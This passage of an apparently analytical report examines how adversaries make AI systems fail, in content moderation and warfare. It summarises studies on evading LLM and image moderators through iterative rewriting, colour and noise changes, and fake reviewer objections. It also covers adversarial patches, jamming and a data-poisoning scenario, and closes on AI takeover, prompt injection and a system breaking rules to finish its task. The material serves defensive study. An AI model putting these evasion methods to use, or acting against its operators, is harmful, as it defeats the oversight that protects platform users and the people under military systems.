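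Traders usually notice a loss quickly because it appears in their accounts, but they may not discover that somebody caused it. Regulators publicly accused Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash. The miss rate for manipulation, as defined here, could therefore be high even if everyone sees the price move. With payment fraud, the cause often becomes clear within days because the victim can spot an unfamiliar payment on a statement.

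The two systems also differ in how much of the harm people can undo. A bank can refund a customer and block a card, although the bank or the shop may bear the loss. A trader can sell unwanted shares, but only at the price others will pay. The index recovered within about twenty minutes of the start of the Flash Crash, but the recovery alone did not repay anyone who had sold at the bottom.

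## Content moderation

Social media platforms remove posts that break the law or their own rules, such as terrorist videos, hate speech and advertisements for illegal gambling. Some users disguise these posts to get them past the platform's software. Others report posts that break no rule, hoping the platform will take them down. Adversaries therefore cause both missed violations and wrongful removals.

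### From upload to appeal

A large platform usually checks an upload in several stages. A matching program compares it with material the platform has already banned. If nothing matches, a classifier scores how likely the post is to break a rule. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual move from small classifiers to large language models for this work. Human moderators review some of the posts, and users can appeal a removal.

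Many sites buy or borrow their classifier from a technology company. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lost in Moderation* that these services return scores and each site decides what to do with them. One site may send only borderline posts to a human reviewer, while another with little money may delete everything above a chosen score. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the widely used Perspective service, discourages full automation.

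| Stage | What an uploader can vary | What the uploader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Picture, sound, length and format | Whether the platform blocks this copy at once |
| Classifier | Spelling, wording and image quality | Whether the post stays up |
| Language-model review | Tone, context and coded meanings | Whether it stays up, and often which rule it broke |
| Human review | Context, and how hard the post is to interpret | The decision and how long it took |
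| Appeal | The explanation offered for the post | Whether the explanation worked |

Uploaders can use each removal to choose their next attempt, much as Tay's attackers could learn from its replies. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain their decisions to users. A user whose harmless post was removed needs that explanation to appeal, but the explanations also help evaders decide what to change.

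*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's moderation service is free, which makes it attractive to small sites. Evaders could also use the free service to test many versions of a picture before uploading one to a site that relies on it.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a man attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Rosen (2019) gave the company's account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook's classifiers also failed to flag it because, Rosen explained, they needed thousands of examples to learn from and such events are rare. If a system also flagged thousands of video-game broadcasts, reviewers could miss a real attack.

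Facebook removed the original video within minutes of hearing from the police, after about 4,000 views. By then, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reported that Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Facebook removed the other 300,000 or so, about 20%, only after users had posted them. If Facebook never found some copies, the share that got past the upload check was higher. According to Tubefilter, people at times uploaded as many as one copy a second to YouTube.

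Facebook blocked copies by hashing the original video, which means reducing it to a short code. This kind of hash gives similar codes to videos that look alike, and two videos count as a match if their codes differ by less than a set amount. The system can therefore recognise a copy that someone has compressed or saved in another format. When someone films a television screen with a phone, the angle, borders and glare change most of the picture, and the code may differ too much from the original's to match. A looser limit would catch more of these recordings but would also block unrelated videos.

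Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Rosen said a core group kept uploading edited copies to defeat detection, while a much larger group altered the video unintentionally, for example by recording their screens. Some people in the larger group wanted to condemn the attack. Facebook did not publish how many of the 300,000 copies came from each group, so the 20% isn't the success rate of deliberate evasion.

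The company responded by matching soundtracks as well as pictures, which catches copies filmed from a screen if the sound is still recognisable. It also added the 800 versions to a database shared by technology companies and began experimenting with sharing web addresses. These measures help mainly with versions that somebody has already found. Four years after the attack, ISD's *Dozens of videos praising Christchurch attack found on TikTok on 4-year anniversary* (2023) described 53 items glorifying it, some with footage from the broadcast.

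### Error rates on ordinary and altered content

A fair test of a moderation model has to count both missed violations and harmless text wrongly blocked, because a model that blocks everything never misses a violation. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test that uses altered Chinese characters, defines the effect of a disguise as the change in each error rate between the original and disguised versions of the same text.

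Hartmann and colleagues measured both errors in commercial text moderation services in 2024, though on different texts. The ordinary set contained real online comments, while the other contained mostly machine-generated statements that express hatred indirectly, without slurs.

| Service | Ordinary: hateful text missed | Ordinary: harmless text flagged | Indirect: hateful text missed | Indirect: harmless text flagged |
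|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

The table omits OpenAI's service because its published error rates on the indirect set are inconsistent with its published accuracy. All four services missed far more of the hateful text in the indirect set than in the ordinary comments, and none flagged more of the harmless text. Google's service missed little of the hateful text in the ordinary comments, but only because it flagged more than half of the harmless comments too. Half of each set was hateful, a much larger share than a typical platform would see. If 1% of comments were hateful, only about one in nine of those flagged by Amazon's service would be hateful, even at its error rates for ordinary comments.

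Disguised wording can also cause false alarms. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small model that screens requests to chatbots. On Russian text, it wrongly flagged 69 of 4,234 harmless requests (1.6%) in their original form and 500 of 3,599 altered ones (13.9%). It also missed 30.7% of harmful requests after they were rewritten informally in a way it had not been trained on. When the developers reduced one kind of error on altered text, the other repeatedly got worse. Defences against evasion may therefore block harmless messages from people who write informally or type carelessly.

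Larger models also struggle with disguised posts. Jian and colleagues collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on real platforms until users reported them. Seven leading language models missed 38.4% of them on average. A program then rewrote the posts over 12 rounds, using the moderator's verdicts to improve its approach. By the end, 80.3% of the posts passed and still had a recognisable harmful meaning. The rate rose from 31.7% to 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 43.3% to 88.8% for GLM 5.1.

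The 38.4% comes from posts that had already fooled a platform, so it is not a miss rate for ordinary harmful posts. The rewriting program also received the moderator's written reasoning, which is probably more than a platform would tell an uploader. Success also depended heavily on the rewriting model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time with a DeepSeek model writing the posts, but only 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which usually refused or wrote something harmless. The study didn't measure false alarms.

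A platform can't rely on keeping its model secret either. When Jian and colleagues took rewrites from attacks on one moderator and tried them on another without further changes, around half worked. Training three smaller models on 5,000 labeled posts made one slightly harder to fool and the other two slightly easier.

Alecci and colleagues tested image services with 1,000 pornographic pictures. They applied simple changes that required no knowledge of the service, and limited the added noise so that the pictures stayed fairly similar to the originals. The last two columns include only pictures that the service had flagged before the changes.

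| Service | Originals missed | Passed after the most effective colour change | Passed after the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3.8% | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Google | 1.5% | 6.3% | 31.7% |
| OpenAI | 8.8% | 8.1% | 30.4% |

This study didn't measure false alarms either, but it found that a change anyone could make in a photo editor got many pictures past Amazon's service.

Some weaknesses can be repaired. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, switched off a single internal component of one classifier, which raised its accuracy on altered text by up to 70.4 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 points. Commercial progress looks slower. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, found that OpenAI's newer moderation model was only slightly more robust to adversarial hate campaigns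 than its predecessor.

### False reports against legitimate speech

Platforms ask users to report posts that software has missed, and attackers can exploit this reporting too. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes reports used to attack a person from "poison reports", which make it harder for a platform to tell true reports from false ones. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes "false flaggers" who reported accounts for harassment that had not happened, often to intimidate or warn someone.

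Most reports may be honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that posts reported by Yahoo Answers users very likely broke the rules. But reports can be accurate on average across a site even when one person is the target of a false reporting campaign. Suppose a platform hides any post that receives 20 reports until a moderator reviews it. A harmless post might almost never reach 20 reports by chance, but 20 people acting together could hide any post they chose. The failure multiplier for wrongful removal would then be very high, even if false reports were a tiny share of the total.

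The platform could give more weight to people whose past reports were accurate, though attackers could build up a good record first. It could also have a person check each post before hiding it, but dangerous posts would stay up longer. After Christchurch, Facebook wanted to act on reports faster. The first person to report the video chose a category other than suicide, so the report did not qualify for the company's accelerated review of recently ended broadcasts. Rosen said the company was looking at adding more categories. Faster review helps in an emergency, but if it is less careful, it also helps people who file false reports.

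Language models add a further weakness, because a false complaint may persuade them. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a model judge a post and then showing it a made-up objection from a supposed reviewer, who argued for the wrong verdict and proposed a different standard for what counts as hateful. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts on one set of social media posts.

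| Model | Harmless posts judged hateful: before and after | Hateful posts judged harmless: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9.9% and 29.4% | 22.3% and 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 19.8% and 61.1% | 10.7% and 35.8% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 8.5% and 69.7% | 35.0% and 40.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.4% and 93.6% | 14.8% and 61.9% |

These objections came through a channel meant for the platform's own reviewers. An outsider would need to gain access to that channel or find a platform that passes users' complaints or appeals to the model. Ignoring all objections would stop the attack but also prevent honest reviewers from correcting mistakes. Instructions to resist manipulation reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

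### Sampling what users actually see

Removal counts and user reports can't reveal how much harmful material remains. A platform can estimate this by drawing random views, meaning occasions on which somebody saw a post, and having people label the posts. Prevalence is the share of views that went to posts that broke a rule. If post $j$ received $C_j$ views, and $Y_j$ is 1 when it broke the rule and 0 otherwise, then

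$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Random sampling of views is hard to evade because a post can enter the sample even if no classifier flagged it. Suppose a campaign of disguised posts receives 0.1% of all views, and the platform samples 10,000 views a day. Each day's sample will contain ten of the campaign's views on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000. The campaign could hide by attracting fewer views, but then it would reach fewer people. Uploaders also learn nothing from being sampled unless the platform acts on the result.

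*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. To find more violations with the same number of labels, the system more often samples posts that a classifier scores as risky, then gives each sampled post less weight the more likely it was to be drawn. A well-disguised post has a low risk score, so it is seldom drawn but counts heavily when it is. Such posts leave the estimate correct on average but make it less precise. Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would be a poor substitute for measuring it.

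Pinterest now uses a language model for most of the labeling, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Before introducing each measure, the company compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. Small errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. If $\theta$ is the true prevalence, $r$ the share of violations that the labeler recognises and $f$ the share of harmless posts that it wrongly labels, the measured prevalence is

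$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Suppose 1,000 of a million views are violations, the labeler recognises 90% of them, and it wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will count 900 real violations and 999 false ones, nearly doubling the true figure. The platform can correct for this if it knows both error rates:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r-f}$$

If a new disguise halves the share of violations that the labeler recognises, and the platform doesn't notice the drop, the corrected estimate will be about half the true prevalence. Human labelers are a useful safeguard. In the study by Jian and colleagues, people saw the harmful meaning in 356 of 438 rewritten posts that had got past a model. *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026) collects 1,700 examples of harmful material that people can read but that is designed to be unreadable to AI moderators.

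Measuring very rare harms requires very large samples. If one view in 100,000 is a violation, a daily random sample of 10,000 views will contain no violations about nine days out of ten. Estimating the prevalence to within about 20% would require labeling nearly 10 million views. The original Christchurch video had about 4,000 views, so a random sample of 10,000 out of a billion views would have had a 4% chance of including one of them.

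Private messages are harder still to sample at random, because the platform would have to read the conversations of people whom nobody suspects, and it can't read end-to-end encrypted messages at all. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found no data on how much child sexual abuse material detection systems miss. Meta had published prevalence figures for other kinds of banned content, but none for child sexual abuse material.

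Public data from the DSA do little to fill the gap. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) reports that platforms classified more than 99% of moderated content as breaking their terms and conditions, rather than as illegal. Platforms don't have to assess the legality of everything they moderate, so illegal content may be underreported. The records also omit content that platforms missed. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential. Even published levels would not give a miss rate directly, because prevalence also falls when fewer people try to post banned material.

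### How much harm one failure does

Exposure is 100% for missed violations, as it is for missed malware. Attempts are also easy to make and very numerous. Perspective alone handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to Hartmann and colleagues. If each request concerned a separate post, an error rate of 0.1% would have produced half a million errors a day.

Most of these errors probably do little harm. An insulting comment may reach a few dozen readers before someone reports it, and a platform can usually delete a post it missed or restore one it wrongly removed. On Yahoo Answers, moderators confirmed the vast majority of valid reports within a day. But if a platform wrongly removes a post about a protest that afternoon, restoring it a day later can be too late to reach its audience.

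Correction works least well when people copy material faster than a platform can find it. Facebook eventually removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the Christchurch attack, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. Deleting the original did not remove a copy on a file-sharing site that Facebook didn't control.

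## Warfare

Armies use AI systems to recognise targets, steer drones and sort intelligence. Enemies have a stronger reason to make these systems fail than spammers do, because a system that works may get them killed. They can also use soldiers, engineers and state funding to attack the systems.

### What an armed force can do

An army can attack on a large scale and change its methods within months. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*. In May, Ukrainian interceptor drones destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. Russia then began using jet-powered drones, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine shot down fewer drones.

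An army can also control the scene that a sensor records. The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum that attacks on everyday AI systems might be rare because they take a lot of effort, such as working out exactly where to stick tape on a stop sign. He expects no such protection in war, where the other side has the time and skill to prepare attacks. Commanders most want to send robots to places too dangerous for soldiers, which are usually the places where the enemy has the most control.

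Developers have little battlefield data. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank report based on dozens of interviews, describes Ukrainian companies training small models on small datasets, some of them from social media. The military has better data but keeps it secret, so it lets companies train their models inside its protected systems. Gaps in the data cause failures even without an enemy. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that a model trained without data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in it.

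An enemy who finds a weakness may hold it back for a decisive moment. Suppose an army discovers a paint pattern that hides its tanks from a detector. Using it in a skirmish would save 5 tanks, but the other side would notice and retrain the detector. Using it on the first day of an offensive would save 200. Waiting would save more tanks on average if the weakness had more than a 2.5% chance (5 divided by 200) of lasting until the offensive. Meanwhile, the detector would have a good record in skirmishes, and its owners would have no way of knowing that the enemy was holding back.

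### Decoys and camouflage

Target recognition software usually detects an object, classifies it (as a tank, for instance) and then tracks it as it moves. Camouflage makes detection and classification harder, while a decoy presents the software with a fake tank. Both armies in Ukraine frequently use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage, according to CSIS, and these confuse people as well as software.

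CSIS says AI can recognise decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for AI. Both may be true because a model can learn to recognise decoys already in use, but not new ones introduced after its training. Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models to keep up with new decoys.

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) repeats the best-known story about fooling a military detector, as told by Phil Root, an official at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day they asked eight Marines to approach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

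This was a small, informal test, and DARPA has not published it as a study. If the eight attempts had been independent, the result would still be consistent with a detection rate of up to about 31%, since a system with that rate would miss all eight people about 5% of the time. But two of the Marines shared a box, so the attempts weren't independent. The story also leaves out how often the system would have detected people walking normally that day. Still, the test shows that people with no technical knowledge of a detector can think of behaviour missing from its training data.

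A more technical disguise is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a detector overlook or misclassify whatever carries it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against a printed patch on 540 frames shot with a phone. Two of the defences removed the patch's effect, but the defences scored 30% to 50% lower when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles. The attack was weaker in bright light. One defence that had done well on digital images did poorly in this test because it mistook people for patches, which would be a serious fault in a system meant to detect soldiers.

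### Jamming and false navigation signals

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view drones, which pilots steer using video from the drone's camera. Jammers drown out the pilot's commands or the satellite navigation signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming brings down at least half of these drones before they reach a target, according to a Forbes report that Euromaidan Press (2025) summarises. A Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor said in July 2024 that most units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%, mainly because of jamming.

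Developers responded with terminal guidance, which is software that steers the drone over the last stretch. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software follows it with the camera even if the radio link fails. CSIS gives these estimates:

| Drones | Strikes that succeed |
|---|---|
| Most small first-person-view drones | 10–15% |
| The same drones with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
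| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20% |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

The method works because the software can lock on from about a kilometre away in combat, while a typical Russian jammer that protects a single vehicle or position reaches 200 to 300 metres. The drone therefore no longer needs its pilot by the time it reaches the jammed area. Units that used eight or nine drones per target can often manage with one or two. This roughly fits the success rates in the table, since a 12% success rate means about eight drones per hit on average.

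Escaping the jamming probably explains only part of the improvement. If jamming stops half of the drones, removing it would only double the success rate, from 10–20% to 20–40%. To account for a rise from 15% to 75%, jamming would have to stop 80% of drones that would otherwise have hit. Guidance may also correct pilots' mistakes and make up for video delays of two to three seconds. Units may also have used their guided drones on easier targets. These figures come from interviews rather than a trial, and a "success" means hitting within a reasonable distance, which may not destroy a tank.

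The commander of a Ukrainian drone unit was less impressed, telling Forbes that his tests of the lock-on system were "quite inconclusive" because the target had to stand out from its background. He disputed that the software outperformed people, saying that a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach the 80% that developers claimed. Summer foliage made targets harder to find, and the software had trouble following soldiers in woodland. Terminal guidance therefore makes a drone less dependent on radio but more dependent on its camera, so soldiers without jammers can still hide from it under trees.

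Early adoption was also slow. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described both armies as still adding limited AI functions to new drones. The newsletter Trench Art has since described terminal guidance as widespread and the jamming problem as largely solved. A pilot told Reuters in November 2025 that his unit could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without terminal guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*).

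Equipment can also fail when it moves from a benign setting to a hostile one. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to military requirements from the early 2010s that were meant for Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rare. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, so Russian jammers could easily disrupt it in Ukraine. Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a successor that can avoid jamming. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

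False navigation signals are harder to notice than jamming. They imitate a satellite's signal but carry the wrong timing, so the receiver calculates a wrong position without losing reception. A pilot can see on the screen when noise is drowning out the signal, but a false position may look normal. One remedy, used by some of Ukraine's long-range drones, is to compare the camera's view with stored maps. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) reports that Australian scientists simulated jamming, optical attacks and navigation attacks against British and American robotic vehicles in late 2023, but it gives no success rates.

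The contest between jamming and satellite navigation can shift quickly. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* describes a study of satellite images by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua. In one area in 2025, Russian guided bombs hit the lines of trees where Ukrainian troops shelter 1.3 times as often as randomly scattered bombs would have. In another area in 2026, the figure was about 2 to 3.5 times. The researchers credit new antennas that separate satellite signals from jamming. However, the areas were different, and Russian crews may have aimed at trees more often. The bombs don't use AI to navigate, but an AI-guided weapon that relies on satellites would face the same jamming.

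### Tampering with data and supplies

*Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (2022), written by Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell for the US military academy at West Point, describes how poisoning might work against an army. Suppose a country knows that its rival is collecting photographs of its tanks to train a detector. The country paints a red star on every tank that the rival is likely to photograph, and the detector learns that enemy tanks have red stars. When war comes, the country removes the stars and the detector overlooks its tanks. The country could also paint stars on civilian vehicles so that the rival attacks civilians.

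No public case shows that anyone has poisoned the training data of a military AI system. An attacker may need very little material, as the experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed for language models. The National Academies committee considers it impossible in practice to test for every trigger, so it recommends making training data hard for attackers to reach and monitoring the system's performance while it runs. It also notes that retraining on battlefield data keeps a model up to date but lets an enemy who controls part of the battlefield influence what the model learns.

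A case from outside AI shows the harm that tampering with supplies can do. In September 2024, thousands of pagers used by the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded at almost the same time, and its hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed at least 37 people and wounded about 3,000. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah bought them, and the pagers had worked normally for months. A fault planted in a drone's software could lie dormant in the same way, though it would have to pass the first inspection and then survive updates and retraining.

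### What military test programmes have found

DARPA ran a programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, to develop defences against attacks such as adversarial patches. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, gave the example of a sticker that makes software classify a tank as a school bus, DefenseScoop reported in *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Pentagon budget documents described existing defences as brittle because their developers had focused on individual attacks and tested the defences weakly. The programme was due to end in the 2024 financial year, and DARPA passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

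GARD's main public results are the testing tools that DARPA's *GARD* lists, including a dataset of physical patches and a test platform called Armory. In one of Armory's baseline tests of object detection, a patch lowered an undefended detector's score from 0.90 to 0.50. With a defence, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.57, so the defence recovered only a small part of the loss. The test used just 20 samples and was a reference for other researchers to improve on, so it doesn't show the best that GARD's teams achieved.

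In 2023 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government, reviewed how the US Air Force tests AI. It found that research on attacks often assumes the attacker has unimpeded access to the model, which ordinary security should prevent. Standard datasets are inadequate for simulating attacks in the field, it found, and defences trained on known attacks don't work against new ones. Making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance. The committee said that neither this trade-off nor the effect of attacks on people working with AI is well understood.

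Its point about access is less reassuring for drones, because many of them crash in enemy territory. Starck and colleagues explain that someone who can feed inputs to a captured system and see its outputs may be able to reconstruct what it has learned, even if its software is encrypted. Ukrainian companies try to prevent this. One widely used targeting system needs a PIN before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone can't simply turn on the targeting. An enemy could also send out different vehicles and watch which ones the drones attack, though this would be slow and expensive.

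In March 2025, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to test AI systems in realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), earlier demonstrations had mostly taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. The 24-month plan includes exercises with ground vehicles and then with drones. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that testers had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

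No failure rate from SABER is public yet. One contractor, Kitware (2026), announced a two-year contract in May 2026 that includes field tests, so the work is likely to continue until 2028. DARPA's *SABER* describes the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield as "largely unknown", because nobody has demonstrated the laboratory attacks in operational conditions. The high success rates in laboratory studies may therefore overstate how often attacks would succeed in real battles, where distance, dust and movement can spoil a carefully designed patch. They could also be too low, since an army can combine several methods.

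### The Patriot losses of 2003

Some of the best-documented failures of automated weapons involved no enemy deception. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. A British inquiry found that the battery had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for its radar. The aircraft's identification system, which should have answered the battery's radio signal, probably wasn't working.

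In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every attack. If the system had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The two aircraft losses amount to one in about 20,000 flights, although many of those flights never came near a Patriot.

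Iraq did not cause these errors, but the prospect of attack had influenced the Patriot's design. The board found that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. A crew that hesitates during such an attack may lose the base it protects. In a war with few missiles and many aircraft, the same approach made misidentifying friendly aircraft more dangerous. The Patriot followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but a learning system could have the same problem if its designers prepared it for a different kind of battle than the one it faces.

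### Confirming a hit

Battle damage assessment is the military term for finding out what a strike achieved. It relies mainly on pictures from drones, aircraft and satellites, because the enemy usually controls the site. Clouds and smoke can delay the pictures, and a burnt-out decoy may look much like a burnt-out tank from above. The enemy may also mislead observers by leaving wrecks in place to attract more bombs or removing them to hide losses.

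NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 shows how far estimates of battle damage can differ. When it ended, US officials said it had destroyed about 120 tanks in Kosovo. A NATO review that September put the number of tanks hit at 93. Newsweek reported in 2000 that a US Air Force team had found only 14 destroyed tanks on the ground. Yugoslav forces had used decoys, and they may also have towed some wrecks away, so 14 could be too low. The number remained unsettled even though NATO had access to the area soon after the bombing stopped, which armies seldom have during a war.

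Terminal guidance can make it harder to confirm what a drone hit. A drone that loses its radio link before impact can still hit something, but it can't send back a picture. The pilot needs a second drone to look, and the enemy may be jamming that one too. The software therefore helps a drone overcome jamming but may increase the share of mistakes that nobody notices.

Errors in intelligence analysis are even harder to find, because they may leave no physical damage to inspect. Danks worries about software that sorts the output of many sensors and passes on only what looks unusual. If an enemy fools it, commanders get a false picture, and the original images may no longer exist to check. An army that discovers how the enemy fooled its system will usually classify the finding, and the enemy will keep quiet about a method that works. Public records of attacks on military AI are therefore likely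 to be much less complete than the incident databases for civilian AI.

### Established and alleged uses of AI in targeting

Reporting from Ukraine shows that software steers drones to targets people have chosen. CSIS found that people still decided whether to attack, and that the available systems were not fully autonomous. American trials look similar. In October 2026, four DARPA ground vehicles found and tracked simulated enemies by themselves, but a person had to approve each shot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

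Claims that drones already choose their own targets are harder to confirm, because footage of a strike doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* believes that AI selects and recognises targets in almost every published Ukrainian video of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines. Another expert in the article warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

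In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli military AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time, but sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a target. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean that about 3,700 were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools that help analysts.

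Israel's military acknowledges using software to help analysts find targets, but outsiders have not been able to verify Lavender's error rate or how long the checks took. Suppliers may not know either. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military had used its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza, but added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. The alleged errors would also be ordinary mistakes rather than the result of enemy deception, so they are not evidence about the failure multiplier.

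### How much can go wrong, and what anyone can undo

Exposure is close to 100% for missed targets, since the enemy decides how its own tanks look and where they go. It is lower for mistaken strikes on civilians or friendly troops, whose appearance the enemy usually doesn't control. Failure is common, but much of it does little harm. If jamming cuts a drone's success rate from 30% to 15%, the failure rate rises from 70% to 85%, a multiplier of only about 1.2, and most of the extra failures are cheap drones crashing in fields. The multiplier for mistaken strikes could be much larger or smaller, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it.

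The miss rate is probably high, especially for false targets and corrupted intelligence. It may be lower for attacks on friendly forces, because an army will usually look for the cause when one of its own aircraft fails to return.

Armies can repair some failures quickly. Ukrainian engineers can retrain a small model and update cheap drones, and a unit can send a second drone if the first one misses. A person can also cancel a strike while the radio link works. If jamming cuts the link, software can keep the drone going, but nobody may be able to stop it, and later corrections cannot undo any deaths it causes.

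## Whether hostile settings carry the greatest risk of losing control of AI

Suppose an army's drone attacks the army's own troops. The enemy may have hacked its software and be steering it, or may have fed it misleading signals so that it mistook its own side for a target. Or a software error may have made it do something its commanders never intended, without any enemy interference. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) lists all three as possible causes of such an accident.

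Each of these is a loss of control if the operators can't promptly stop the drone. But adversaries don't affect all three the same way, so hostile settings could carry the greatest risk of one but not another.

### Takeover, malfunction and systems that act on their own

In a takeover, an adversary decides what the system does next. A takeover can't happen without an adversary, so the failure multiplier has no useful denominator, and takeovers should become more common as adversarial pressure rises. A successful prompt injection is a limited takeover, because the agent carries out a stranger's instructions. In a 2018 paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Peter Eckersley warned that an attacker who can seize one drone may be able to seize every drone that runs the same code. He also expected people far from the machine to take longer to notice a takeover.

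An adversary can make a system malfunction without breaking into it. In the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus Comiter (2019) describes how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a driverless car classify the sign as a green light. The attacker may want to cause damage, hide something, or make the owners lose faith in the system and turn it off. Systems also malfunction by accident, so the risk of malfunction with an adversary can be compared with the risk without one. Evidence from cyber defence, finance, content moderation and war suggests that adversaries often multiply this risk by a large factor.

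A system can also act against its operators' intentions with no adversary involved, for example by breaking rules to finish its task. Having more attackers doesn't directly cause more of these failures, but a hostile setting can make them more likely or more harmful, because opponents hide information from each other and leave each other little time to respond. Scharre adds that opposing systems may interact in ways that neither side predicted, since neither will show the other its algorithms.

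His main example is from September 26, 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm, and nobody had tried to deceive the system. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike of only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. Fear of an American attack made the error far more dangerous. Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide, and they couldn't have trusted an American denial. A failure multiplier would not capture this added danger, because it measures how often a system fails and not what is at stake when it does.

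### The case for ranking military use highest

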